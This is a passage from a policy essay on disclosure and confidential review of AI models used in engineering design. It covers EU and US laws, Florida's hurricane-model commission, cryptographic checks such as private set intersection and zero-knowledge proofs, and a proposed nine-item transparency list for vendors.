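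Article 10 requires the data themselves to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the intended use. A regulator can enforce this, but the engineer would have to trust that the vendor has complied. Shen and colleagues note that checking whether data are representative requires a large random sample or the whole data set, which is more than vendors must give their customers.

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the vendor of a high-risk system and any company from which it buys a model or component. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and help that the vendor needs to comply. It may protect trade secrets, and it does not cover the end user.

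The Act requires less disclosure for critical infrastructure systems than for most other high-risk systems. Vendors must register most Annex III systems in a public European database, but critical infrastructure systems go into national registers. Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them, but it excludes critical infrastructure systems.

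An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, even the vendor of the pressure-monitoring model has no duty under these articles to provide the file or the instructions.

### Language models inside engineering software

The rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. These models can perform many different tasks, so the rules cover the large language models behind chat assistants but not a surrogate model that predicts only the strength of castings.

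Under Article 53, the developer of such a model must give information to companies that build it into their products. This includes the type and origin of the training data, how the developer selected and processed the data, and the model's capabilities and limits. A design software company that builds an assistant on another firm's model can therefore learn more than the "N/A (third-party model)" entry on its transparency card suggests. But Article 53 does not require the company to pass this information on to engineers.

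The developer must also publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission issued a template for this in July 2025, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers who do not comply. The template covers the main data sets, the most important websites from which the developer collected text, and whether it used customers' data or synthetic data. For most developers, the list of websites must cover the top 10 per cent by volume of content.

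An engineer could use such a list to see whether an assistant's training data included much material from a standards organisation's website, but not to see which editions of a standard the model had learned from. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, makes a similar criticism on behalf of authors, who want to know whether developers used particular works. He argues that the summary serves regulators better than it serves people who would act on the information.

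### California's training data summaries

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover the data's sources and approximate quantity, the types of labels, any cleaning, when the data were collected and any use of synthetic data. It must also state whether the data include personal information or copyrighted material.

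The types of label and the collection dates would be useful for the casting program. But AB 2013 covers only generative AI, which it defines as systems that produce synthetic content, such as text and images, resembling their training data. A chat assistant fits this definition most clearly. A generative design program might fit if it learned from earlier designs, but one that only runs an evolutionary algorithm has no training data to describe. A surrogate that returns 420 kN, a classifier that marks cracks and a model that ranks pipes probably fall outside the definition.

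The law became narrower and vaguer as it passed through the legislature. According to Shen and colleagues, the bill first required "a description" of the data, and committee amendments reduced this to a high-level summary. Later amendments allowed general ranges instead of exact quantities and limited the law to generative AI. Some opponents had wanted disclosure only for high-risk systems. That limit might have suited engineering better, since a model that ranks gas pipes can do more harm than many image generators.

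The first disclosures were mostly general. OpenAI's short summary named publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google published one brief statement for generative services as different as advertising and its Gemini assistant, and acknowledged that the data may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail, including how it acquired and processed data. Shen and colleagues found none of the three specific enough to guarantee the protection of personal data or copyright. An engineer would also have trouble using them, because a category as broad as "publicly available data" doesn't show which building codes, if any, were included.

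The AI company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it takes trade secrets in breach of the Fifth Amendment and compels speech in breach of the First. xAI also argued that the information would help competitors more than consumers. Shen and colleagues see this as an example of their specification gap, because the law does not make clear how its disclosures would serve consumers. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had described its supposed secrets too generally, but did not make a final decision on whether the law is constitutional. The ruling suggests that a vendor who objects to a short summary will have to explain what is unusual about its data rather than simply assert that all information about training data is secret.

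AB 2013 does not name an enforcement agency. California's attorney general can probably act under the state's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs would have to show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure itself. An engineering firm that paid for repairs after a wrong recommendation would find this hard to prove. Under the EU AI Act, fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

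### The rise and repeal of model cards in hospitals

The closest precedent for an engineer buying software comes from American hospitals. Clinicians, like engineers, use professional judgment to evaluate recommendations whose logic belongs to a vendor. For nearly two years, a federal rule called HTI-1 required vendors to disclose much of the kind of information that is kept secret about the casting program.

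The rule came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health records software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96 per cent of hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Hospitals and doctors have a financial reason to choose these products, because eligible providers need them to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, as The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains.

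HTI-1 applied to predictive tools that vendors supplied with certified software, such as sepsis warnings. For each tool, the vendor had to provide 31 items of information, called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay about the rule's repeal, lists among them the tool's developer and funder, intended use and patients, known risks, training data, validation process, performance and maintenance plan. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the vendor also had to state uses the tool was not intended for and describe the training and test data. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language version of this information from within the software.

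AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* describes the attributes as a way for organisations to evaluate whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. One attribute concerned how relevant the training data were to the place where the hospital would use the tool. The equivalent for the Florida roof would be a statement comparing the castings in the vendor's training data with a casting whose walls are 70 millimetres thick.

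Vendors had to comply by the end of 2024. In December 2025 ONC proposed a second rule, HTI-5, that would "fully remove" the model card requirements, according to its fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the reasons in the proposal were that the cards had not been shown to be clinically useful and that removing them fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

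ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the proposal as a whole, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements for decision tools unchanged. Other hospitals and clinicians objected that removing standard disclosures would shift the work of vetting AI from vendors to healthcare providers, as The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports.

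ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026, effective 28 December. It dropped many of its other proposals and removed only 14 of the 60 certification criteria, rather than the proposed 34. But according to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), the rule removed every source attribute requirement, along with vendors' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Hospitals that want the information must now ask for it in their contracts. ONC may return to AI oversight in a later rule, HTI-6.

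According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC justified the repeal by arguing that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for a federal rule against discrimination. The essay replies that the main readers were the committees that choose a hospital's tools and later check them against the vendor's claims, not clinicians at the bedside. It adds that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

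The reply is persuasive, because how often clinicians open a card measures only one of its uses. A hospital committee that reads a card once can reject a tool that would otherwise have scored thousands of patients. But showing that the cards worked would require evidence that committees had rejected or restricted tools because of them, and the objections contain no such evidence. The cards were also required for only two years.

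The case against the cards is weaker for engineering. An engineer has days or weeks to consider a warning before sealing the drawings, while a doctor on a ward may have seconds. In a small firm, the person who chooses the casting program may also rely on it.

ONC's cost argument would apply to engineering vendors too, although the savings may not reach customers. The Legal 500 notes that ONC's analysis assumes vendors will invest the savings instead of lowering their prices. The department that oversees ONC estimates savings of about $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule and does not show what the cards cost.

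### Software whose advice a professional can review

Another American health law, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, gives vendors a reason to disclose voluntarily. It exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software qualifies only if it lets clinicians independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

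To qualify for the exemption, the software must also support a healthcare professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition, and it must not analyse medical images or certain kinds of signal. A program that finds fractures on X-rays therefore cannot use the exemption, even if its vendor explains the program fully. A comparable engineering tool would be a classifier that finds cracks on weld radiographs.

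The FDA reissued its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. For the independent-review test, it recommends a plain-language account of the software's logic, the data behind it and the validation results. The account should let clinicians judge whether the data represent their patients. The software should also point out relevant information missing for the individual patient. The FDA doubts that a professional has enough time in an emergency to review the basis of the advice.

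The casting program would fail such a test because it gives the engineer a number and a green mark but not the range of its training data, its accuracy for thick walls or the rule for the mark. It could come much closer to passing if the vendor displayed those three items and the most similar castings with their measured strengths. That would also help the engineer meet the licensing duty to control the decision to rely on the number.

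The test is attractive because it depends on what a professional can do with the information, which makes it closer to an audit than a list of data categories is. But it is hard to apply, because a vendor could attach a fluent explanation or a SHAP chart and claim that the user can review the recommendation, even though experiments have given little support for relying on such explanations to catch errors. The FDA's emphasis on data and validation makes such a claim harder to make, but its guidance is not binding.

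The exemption also encourages disclosure only where vendors would otherwise face regulation. Medical vendors who keep the basis secret may have to go through FDA review, and they can avoid that cost by disclosing enough. Vendors of ordinary structural design software need no comparable approval before they sell it, so the same exemption would give them no reason to disclose.

### Evidence after an accident

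The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which replaces a 1985 directive, requires disclosure only after something has gone wrong. It makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, and the injured person does not have to prove negligence. The directive explicitly defines software, including AI, as a product.

Suppose the roof in Lyon collapses because the casting fails at 250 kN, and a falling beam injures a visitor, who sues the vendor. Under Article 9, if the visitor presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, they can ask the court to order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. This could include the range of castings in the training data and the vendor's own tests on thick walls. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the vendor to present the evidence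 in an easily understandable form.

If the vendor refuses to comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the program was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The vendor can rebut these presumptions, for example by showing that the foundry had left large pores in the casting.

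Under these rules, a vendor gains little in court from secrecy, because refusing to disclose can create a presumption against it. If nobody can explain the vendor's model, the injured person may face a lower standard of proof. A liability cap in the software licence doesn't limit what the vendor owes injured people either, because the directive prevents manufacturers from excluding or limiting that liability by contract.

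The directive helps the engineer and the firm much less. Only natural persons can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The firm could not use it to recover the cost of strengthening the roof, and an engineer who discovered the error before anyone was hurt would have no claim. Both would have to rely on the contract with the vendor or on other national law.

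The visitor may face a further obstacle because the directive covers software but not information as such. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it contained inaccurate health advice. A vendor might similarly argue that the 420 kN figure was only information for a professional to judge. The visitor would reply that the fault was in a program whose sole purpose was to calculate such figures. The visitor's argument seems stronger because the directive expressly names software, but the courts have not settled how it applies to design tools.

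The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to put it into national law. The 1985 rules still govern older products. A program first sold in 2025 may come under the new rules if its vendor later modifies it substantially, which could include retraining the model. If a country misses the deadline, the visitor could not normally enforce the directive directly against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

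### Enforcement and the use of disclosures

A required disclosure is of little value if nobody checks it. Shen and colleagues illustrate this with American food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI labels. In random samples from 1994, the FDA found that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Yet between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. An AI vendor's statement would be harder to check than the vitamin C content of a carton of juice, which a laboratory can measure, because a regulator who has only the casting program cannot measure how many of its training labels came from real tests. The regulator would need access to the data or a complaint from someone who had worked on them.

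Even accurate disclosures may not change what companies do. After US law required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, partly because declaring too much was less risky for companies than declaring too little. Software vendors have a similar incentive to attach every available warning to every feature. If a vendor labeled all its tools "Not for safety-critical use", an engineer could not tell from the label which had performed badly in tests.

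Buyers also need alternatives. Shen and colleagues point out that consumers cannot avoid an objectionable data practice if every good model depends on it. A specialised engineering tool may have few competitors, but engineers can often go back to a conventional simulation or a physical test. Knowing that the thickest casting in the training data measured 40 millimetres could therefore change the engineer's decision even if no competing program had better data.

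Competitors can sometimes enforce disclosure where regulators do not. An American law lets companies sue rivals over misleading statements, and the juice company POM Wonderful used it to sue Coca-Cola over its claims about the pomegranate juice in a drink. A rival of the casting vendor could use laboratory tests to challenge a published claim that predictions are within 10 per cent of measured strength, but it would find much less to challenge in a summary that described the training data only as "synthetic".

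## Checking secret data and models in confidence

A regulator can check a vendor's statement about its training data without publishing the data. In a confidential inspection, reviewers promise not to disclose the secret data or models they examine, and publish only their conclusions. Florida has reviewed commercial hurricane models in roughly this way for decades, and cryptographic methods can now do some of the checking without showing the secrets to anyone. How much of this checking an engineer needs depends on how good the vendor's reasons for secrecy are.

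### The vendor's reasons for secrecy

Suppose the vendor of the casting program paid $5,000 for each of 2,000 destructive tests, or $10 million in total. A rival who obtained the results could train an equally good model for little more than the price of the computing time, and sell it for less. A vendor who expected this would have less reason to pay for tests, and might use a cheap formula to label its castings instead. Secrecy can therefore lead to better training data.

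The vendor may not have the right to publish some of the data. Customers may have supplied records of their own castings in confidence, and removing the names does little to hide a customer's identity if only one stadium has a joint of that shape. A record of a failure could also embarrass a foundry or help someone sue it. If the vendor bought other records from a laboratory, the licence may forbid sharing them.

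Disclosure can also create security risks. A list of a gas network's weakest mains would help a saboteur, and someone with the weights of a weld classifier could search for ways to make a cracked weld look sound. Rivals can copy a model without its weights or data by requesting 50,000 predictions and training their own model on the results. Vendors therefore have a fair reason to limit bulk queries, although outside testers may want to make them too.

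These reasons protect some kinds of information much better than others:

| Reason | What it protects | What the vendor could still disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in tests | Individual test results | The number of tests, the range of castings, the source of the labels |
| Customers' confidentiality | Records that could identify a project | Totals and ranges across many projects |
| Licences on bought data | The bought records | The share of the data that was bought, and accuracy on the vendor's own tests |
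| Security | Weights, and the location of weak assets | Error rates for each type of defect |
| Copying by rivals | Weights, training methods and unlimited queries | Error rates, known limits and the version number |

If the vendor revealed an average error of 8 per cent for walls of 20 to 40 millimetres and 30 per cent for thicker ones, a rival could not copy the product from those figures. The rival's sales staff would certainly quote the 30 per cent, and the vendor would lose out, but because buyers had learned how well the product works. Revealing the range of wall thicknesses is usually harmless, though a maximum of 70 millimetres could identify a customer if only one orders walls that thick.

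Under Florida law, a trade secret must have economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The rule for the green mark may fail this test, since an engineer could find the margin by raising the required load in steps, if the licence allows it. The weights in a failure ranking are more likely to qualify, because they may reflect years of experience and a rival could copy them quickly.

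### How Florida reviews hurricane models

Insurers use catastrophe models to price home insurance. These models simulate many hurricanes and estimate the wind at each building, the resulting damage and the insured losses. As with a ranking of water mains, severe events are too rare to show soon whether a model is right.

Florida's legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995 to judge such models. The companies that made the models refused to reveal their secrets at the commission's public meetings, because competitors sat in the audience or could read the transcripts. But they were willing to reveal everything if the information stayed confidential and under their control. In 2005 the legislature exempted these secrets from the state's laws on public records and public meetings.

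The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) sets out the current procedure. Its 38 standards cover general matters, meteorology, statistics, the vulnerability of buildings, actuarial calculations and computing. For most of them, the vendor must answer a list of questions in writing, and the Commission publishes the answers of every vendor whose model it accepts. The Commission wrote the questions so that vendors can answer them without revealing trade secrets. A vendor cannot avoid a question by promising to show the material to reviewers later.

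The vendor also runs the model on cases that the Commission supplies. Some are imaginary houses, such as a weak timber-frame house from 1980 with its roof nailed to the walls, and a strong one from 2007 with metal straps and protected windows. Reviewers check that the predicted losses change logically from one house to another, much as an engineer might check that a tool predicts a thicker casting will be stronger. Vendors may keep the results of this test secret, but they must publish the model's average losses for each postal area.

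A group of outside experts called the Professional Team then visits the vendor. In November 2025 it had eleven members, including meteorologists, statisticians, engineers, actuaries and computer scientists. They can read the code and data, including any insurance claims and laboratory results the vendor has received since the last review. They also supervise a live run of the model so the vendor cannot recalibrate it to produce the desired answers. If they find a fault, they are not allowed to tell the vendor how to correct it. The vendor can fix it during the visit or ask for another visit.

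The team writes a public report on what it examined and which standards needed further work before it could verify them. The vendor can remove trade secrets from the report. If the team disputes that a passage is secret, the passage goes into a sealed envelope, which staff open at a closed meeting of the Commission.

At that meeting the vendor presents its secrets to the commissioners, who leave their phones outside and hand over their notes at the end. Staff record the session. The commissioners may vote only afterwards, in public, and a model must meet every standard to pass the review.

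The 2025 standards include, for the first time, a standard on the use of AI. The vendor must document where it used AI to develop or run the hurricane model, how it collected the data and trained the AI, and how it measured the AI's effectiveness. Commissioners will discuss these uses in the closed meeting. Vendors have until 1 November 2026 to submit their models, and the votes are due between May and July 2027, so no model has yet been through a full review under this standard.

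### What acceptance in Florida means

Six organisations' models passed under the 2023 standards. One vendor, Verisk, has passed under all 21 sets of standards since 1996. Vendors can correct faults before the vote or withdraw, so these results do not necessarily mean that the reviewers are lenient. The Commission's list includes only accepted models, so it gives no failure rate.

There is some evidence that the vendors do not control the standards. *Florida Commission On Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Holds 2-Day Meeting* (2007), by the law firm Colodny Fass, reports that the Commission rejected nearly all the changes that private modelling companies proposed that year. The report is old and does not give the Commission's reasons.

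The Commission accepts a model as accurate if it meets the Commission's standards. It says this does not necessarily mean that the model matches known facts exactly. One standard covers how well the model reproduces losses from past hurricanes, but an accepted model can still be wrong about losses from future ones.

Commissioners do not see everything either. Vendors must withhold from the closed meeting anything their contracts with other companies forbid them to disclose. If the casting vendor had bought half its test results under such a contract, a Florida-style commission might have to vote without seeing them. The Professional Team is not allowed to discuss a vendor's secrets with commissioners on its own initiative. At the closed meeting, it mainly confirms that the vendor's account matches what the team saw on its visit.

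The Commission also needs members who can judge what they are shown. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Commission Members* (2025) lists a statistician as chair in January 2025, an expert in insurance finance, and an actuary from the industry. By November all three seats were vacant, along with those for meteorology and computer systems. Only seven of twelve members remained, the minimum for an official vote, so a single absence would have prevented the Commission from voting. The Professional Team still had experts in most of the missing subjects, but its members do not vote.

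### California's review of wildfire models

California reviewed its first wildfire models in 2025, under regulations adopted in December 2024. The California Department of Insurance's *Public Notice of the Issuance of a Pre-Application Required Information Determination* (2025) describes the review of Verisk's model, which took about five months. The Department's Model Advisor published a checklist, then examined confidential documents, including the methodology, input and output logs, and version control records. She also gave Verisk input data for test runs, to see how the results responded to vegetation, building features and policy terms. She found the results logically consistent with the methodology and with Verisk's own validation.

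California gave outsiders a larger part in the review than Florida does in its closed meetings:

| | Florida | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the secrets | A team of experts, then commissioners | The Model Advisor |
| Role of outsiders | They attend public meetings but not closed ones | Participants question the vendor during the review |
| Who decides | Commissioners, by public vote | The Model Advisor |
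| What the public receives | The vendor's answers, the team's report and the vote | The information the Model Advisor specifies, once an insurer uses the model in a rate application |
| How long the decision lasts | Until a fixed date, 1 November 2029 for the next round | Four years, unless the vendor changes the model substantively |

Members of the public had to petition to take part, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Insurance Model Advisor and Pre-Application Required Information Determination Procedure*. They attended 13 sessions with Verisk that included a demonstration of the model and detailed discussions of each component. The Department addressed its notice to both Verisk and Consumer Watchdog, a consumer group.

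Under California's publication rule, a vendor can keep the specified information confidential until someone relies on the model in a rate application, when the information becomes public. This part of the rule would suit engineering software. The casting program's vendor, for example, would have to release a file when an engineer first sealed drawings based on the program's predictions. A vendor would probably object that a single sale could then expose its secrets, so what goes in the file matters a great deal.

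### Asking whether a case was in the training data

Some questions are narrow enough for software to answer without human reviewers. The Florida firm could use a membership query to find out whether the vendor trained on any of the twenty castings the firm wants to use as a test. Neither side wants to send its records to the other.

A method called private set intersection lets them compare the records without exchanging them. Both sides write every casting in an agreed format, with the same units and rounding, and use a public formula to turn each record into a large number *h*. The firm chooses a secret number *a* and the vendor a secret number *b*. Each side raises its own numbers to its secret power and sends them to the other side, which raises them to its own power. The calculation uses modular arithmetic, which makes the secret powers impractical to recover. Because

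(*h*ᵃ)ᵇ = (*h*ᵇ)ᵃ

a casting that appears in both collections produces the same final number on both sides. The firm learns which of its castings match but practically nothing about the vendor's others, except how many there are.

The method finds only exact matches, so it misses a match if the values were rounded differently. A search for similar castings would be more useful but would reveal more of the training data. If a casting has two properties, a rival who learns the exact distances from three chosen designs to the same training case can calculate both properties of that case. With ten properties, eleven distances are enough. To reduce this risk, the vendor could limit the number of queries or give distances only in broad bands.

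The vendor could also leave records out of the comparison. Shen and colleagues distinguish between checking that the disclosed data were used in training and checking that the developer disclosed all the data it used. The second check is very difficult, because an outsider needs to know which missing records to look for. Suspiciously accurate predictions for the firm's castings may be evidence that its records were used, but the evidence is weak, since the model may just be good at castings of that kind.

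### Testing inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a part of a computer where the hardware isolates a program and its data from everyone, including the computer's owner. The vendor and the firm first agree on a short test program. The processor then produces a signed fingerprint of the program it has loaded, so both sides can check that it is the one they agreed on. The vendor sends its encrypted model, the firm sends its data on the twenty castings, and the program returns only the agreed result, such as the average error and the largest overestimate.

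A program inside an enclave could also examine the training data. It could count the castings with walls thicker than 40 millimetres, or find the five most like the one for the roof and report only their failure loads. Calculations in an enclave usually run at close to normal speed, so even a large model need not be a great obstacle.

The result can still leak secrets if users choose their questions cleverly. Suppose the enclave reports an average error of 9.10 per cent for 200 castings, and 9.05 per cent after a user removes one of them. The error on that casting must then be

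200 × 9.10 − 199 × 9.05 = 19.05 per cent.

To prevent this, the program should not report on groups that differ by only a few cases. The parties also have to trust the processor's maker. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by observing signals such as timing and memory use. A vendor might accept that risk for a model's weights but not for a customer's confidential designs.

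The signed fingerprint identifies the program, but it doesn't show that the data are genuine. A vendor could load doctored training records, or a better model than the one it sells. Comparing the tested model's fingerprint with the product's would expose the switched model, but only laboratory records or people who worked on the data could expose the doctored records.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

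A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. The vendor could use one to show that its secret model has an average error of 8 per cent on a given set of castings.

The vendor first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital seal that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on the test set and produces a proof that the sealed model gave the stated score. Anyone can check the proof, usually much faster than they could run the test. If the test castings are also secret, the vendor can seal them the same way.

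Many such proofs work by turning the calculation into equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If *d* is a million and the checker picks a point at random from 10¹⁸ possibilities, a false equation passes with a probability of at most

10⁶ / 10¹⁸ = 10⁻¹²

or one in a trillion. Other cryptographic steps hide the weights while still allowing the check.

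The main limit is that producing the proof can take thousands of times as long as running the model. If it takes 10,000 times as long, a one-second test, which is plausible for a small model of castings, would need just under three hours to prove. A one-hour test of a large flow surrogate would need more than a year on the same computer. The proof system may also require the vendor to round the model's numbers, and the vendor would then have to show that the rounded model and the product give nearly the same predictions.

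Even a perfect proof of the score does not show that the test was relevant. If all 200 test castings had walls of 20 to 40 millimetres, a proof that the average error was 8 per cent would not show how accurate the model is for the 70-millimetre wall in the Florida roof. The vendor may also have trained the model on the test castings, or calculated their failure loads from a formula instead of measuring them. A proof could rule out exact duplicates between the training and test data if the vendor also sealed its training data, but no calculation can establish that a laboratory broke a casting at 420 kN.

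The engineer therefore needs someone to judge the test itself. An independent laboratory could choose thick castings, break them, and keep the results secret until the vendor has sealed its model. The vendor could not have trained the model on those results, and a proof or an enclave would only have to confirm the score.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

A vendor that hires its own reviewer can choose a lenient one, and a reviewer who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard a company's internal audits as credible and independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. Using an outside reviewer solves only part of this problem if the vendor can replace a critical reviewer.

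In Florida, the State Board of Administration, which houses the Commission, selects the Professional Team and signs contracts with its members. It considers their expertise, fees and conflicts of interest. The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, a state fund that reimburses insurers, pays the Commission's expenses. The fund's own premiums must rely on accepted methods where feasible, so the fund also depends on the quality of the review. It is not entirely neutral, because whether a model predicts high or low losses affects what the fund charges.

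A government reviewer can have other interests too. The California Department of Insurance (2025) promoted its wildfire reviews as part of a strategy under which insurers would write more policies in high-risk areas. The Department therefore had a reason to want usable models soon, though this does not show that its interest influenced the Model Advisor's findings.

For engineering software, cost is a bigger obstacle. Five specialists who each spend five days with a vendor and charge $2,000 a day would cost $50,000, before travel and preparation. A vendor with 1,000 customers could recover this by charging each of them $50, but one with 20 would have to charge $2,500. A review therefore makes more sense for a widely used program than for one made for a few unusual jobs, even if those jobs carry more risk.

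A public model is an alternative to inspecting secret ones. Florida has a public hurricane model, developed at Florida International University, and the Commission reviews it alongside the commercial models. A 2025 Florida Senate bill proposed moving it to Florida State University, with $5 million a year and a one-time $1.5 million. That is a lot of money for one model, but the model would give users a comparison that does not depend on a vendor's secrets.

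### Whether an engineer may rely on a review

Florida's insurers can rely on the Commission without understanding the secret parts of a model, because the law requires them to rely on it. When an insurer asks the state to approve its rates, it must use methods and models that the Commission has found accurate or reliable, and it may not adjust them.

The engineer with the casting has no such protection. Florida's rule on software makes engineers responsible for the results even if someone else has reviewed the program. A confidential review could still be good evidence that the engineer acted carefully, much as a laboratory's certificate supports the use of a batch of steel. Nuclear buyers accept a survey of a supplier's records as part of the evidence that its software is acceptable.

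How far the engineer can rely on the review depends on what the reviewer publishes. A certificate that calls the program "acceptable" would not show whether it works for a 70-millimetre wall. The reviewer could instead state, without revealing any test result, that the training data contained 1,400 laboratory tests on walls of 20 to 40 millimetres and none on thicker walls. The engineer could then, without seeing the data, decide not to use the prediction and explain why to another engineer.

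### When a review expires

A review covers the version that the reviewers examined. In Florida, a vendor that discovers a difference between the accepted model and the one its customers use must report it immediately. If no results change, the vendor only has to document the difference. If average losses in any postal area change by up to 1 per cent, it has to correct the model promptly and return to the Commission for a vote. A larger change suspends acceptance at once, and the vendor normally has 60 days to correct the model. Planned updates that leave Florida's results unchanged follow a simpler procedure.

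If the casting program had the same limit, an update that lowered the prediction by 2.4 per cent, from 420 to 410 kN, would suspend the review. The limit would also apply to updates that made the model more accurate, so a vendor that retrained its model every month would rarely have a valid review. Such a vendor could keep selling a reviewed version for work that engineers intend to seal, and offer the newer version for early designs.

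A model's acceptance under Florida's 2025 standards ends on 1 November 2029, even if the vendor changes nothing, because newer data and science may be available by then. Insurers can keep using the model in rate filings for another 120 days. An insurer can then apply for new rates with a newer model, but an engineer can't easily replace a casting that already supports a roof.

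## What transparency requirements for engineering software should contain

One line giving the thickest wall in the training data would be enough for the engineer in Florida to refuse the 420 kN without a confidential review. A transparency requirement for engineering software could consist of a page of such lines, which the vendor fills in for each version, and a few customer rights in the licence. Each item should allow a check that secrecy now prevents, since otherwise it only adds paperwork.

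### Nine items and the checks they allow

Several of these items already exist in other fields. Suppliers of tools for designing cars and aircraft can give customers a qualification kit, which may include the tool's functions, domain of use, error messages and test reports. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) adds that the customer is still fully responsible for qualifying the tool. The kit helps the customer meet that responsibility, which is much like the engineer's. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues list twelve requirements for AI assistants in aerospace analysis, including fixed versions, a record of every step and retesting after any change.

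The other items are inferred from the evidence on deep beams, unfamiliar designs and people who review predictions.

| What the vendor provides | Check it allows | Where the item comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Domain of applicability: the range of each input, and how many training cases lie in each part of it | Whether the design is an extrapolation | Ranges exist in qualification kits and pipeline inspection; case numbers are inferred |
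| Origin of the data and labels | Whether a good score means agreement with physical tests or only with a formula | Nuclear inspection; EU rules for high-risk AI |
| Held-out results by subgroup, with overestimates shown separately | How large an error to expect on this design | Exists for types of pipe defect; inferred for other tools |
| Decision criteria that the user can see and set | Whether the recommendation survives the project's own costs and margins | Visible criteria exist in PHMSA's pipeline ranking; the right to set them is inferred |
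| Uncertainty with each output, and a warning for unfamiliar inputs | Whether the margin is larger than the likely error | Inferred |
| Version number and notice of changes | Whether earlier tests still apply | Aviation; guides to AI contracts |
| Logs | Which version, inputs and settings produced a sealed result | Proposed for aerospace |
| Permission to test the tool and publish the results | Whether the vendor's figures hold on other firms' cases | Inferred |
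| Notice of known failures | Whether a past or current job contains a known error | Aviation |

A tool can give a narrow uncertainty range for an unfamiliar design and still be wrong, so the vendor should report how often the measured values in held-out cases fell inside the tool's ranges. If a program gives a 90 per cent range with every prediction, but only 160 of 200 measured strengths fall inside their ranges, the actual coverage is about 80 per cent and the ranges are too narrow.

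A change notice should state how much the software's predictions have changed. The vendor could keep a fixed set of designs, run each new version on them and report how many predictions moved by more than 2 per cent. In aviation, a change to a qualified tool triggers a similar check. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches software for errors, warns that each release with changed capabilities may need a new qualification. The requirements it lists for a qualified tool include a process for reporting and resolving anomalies.

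The right to publish test results matters because one firm's tests provide little evidence that the software is safe. If a firm runs twenty tests and finds no unsafe results, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 14 per cent. If ten firms each ran twenty tests on the same version, also found no unsafe results and published them, the bound would fall to 1.5 per cent, provided that the tests were independent and resembled the software's future work.

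The list leaves out source code, model weights and individual training records because they contain most of what a rival could copy. It also leaves out charts that explain a prediction, because the experiments with reviewers give little reason to require them. A vendor could keep any listed item secret by writing "not disclosed" beside it. The engineer would then know which check was impossible and could rely on the tool for fewer decisions.

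### How aviation and the car industry classify tools

Asking for all nine items on every feature would waste effort. The number an engineer needs depends on how serious an error would be and whether the engineer can check the output independently. Aviation and the car industry already combine these two factors to decide how much evidence a software tool needs.

The aviation procedure is a standard called DO-330. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), accepts it as one way to qualify the tools that developers use to write and check aircraft software. A tool needs no qualification if someone independently verifies its output. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), from a group of users of these standards called the Forum for Aeronautical Software, gives the example of a compiler. A compiler turns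 source code into a program that a computer can run. Developers test that program anyway, so they don't need to qualify the compiler.

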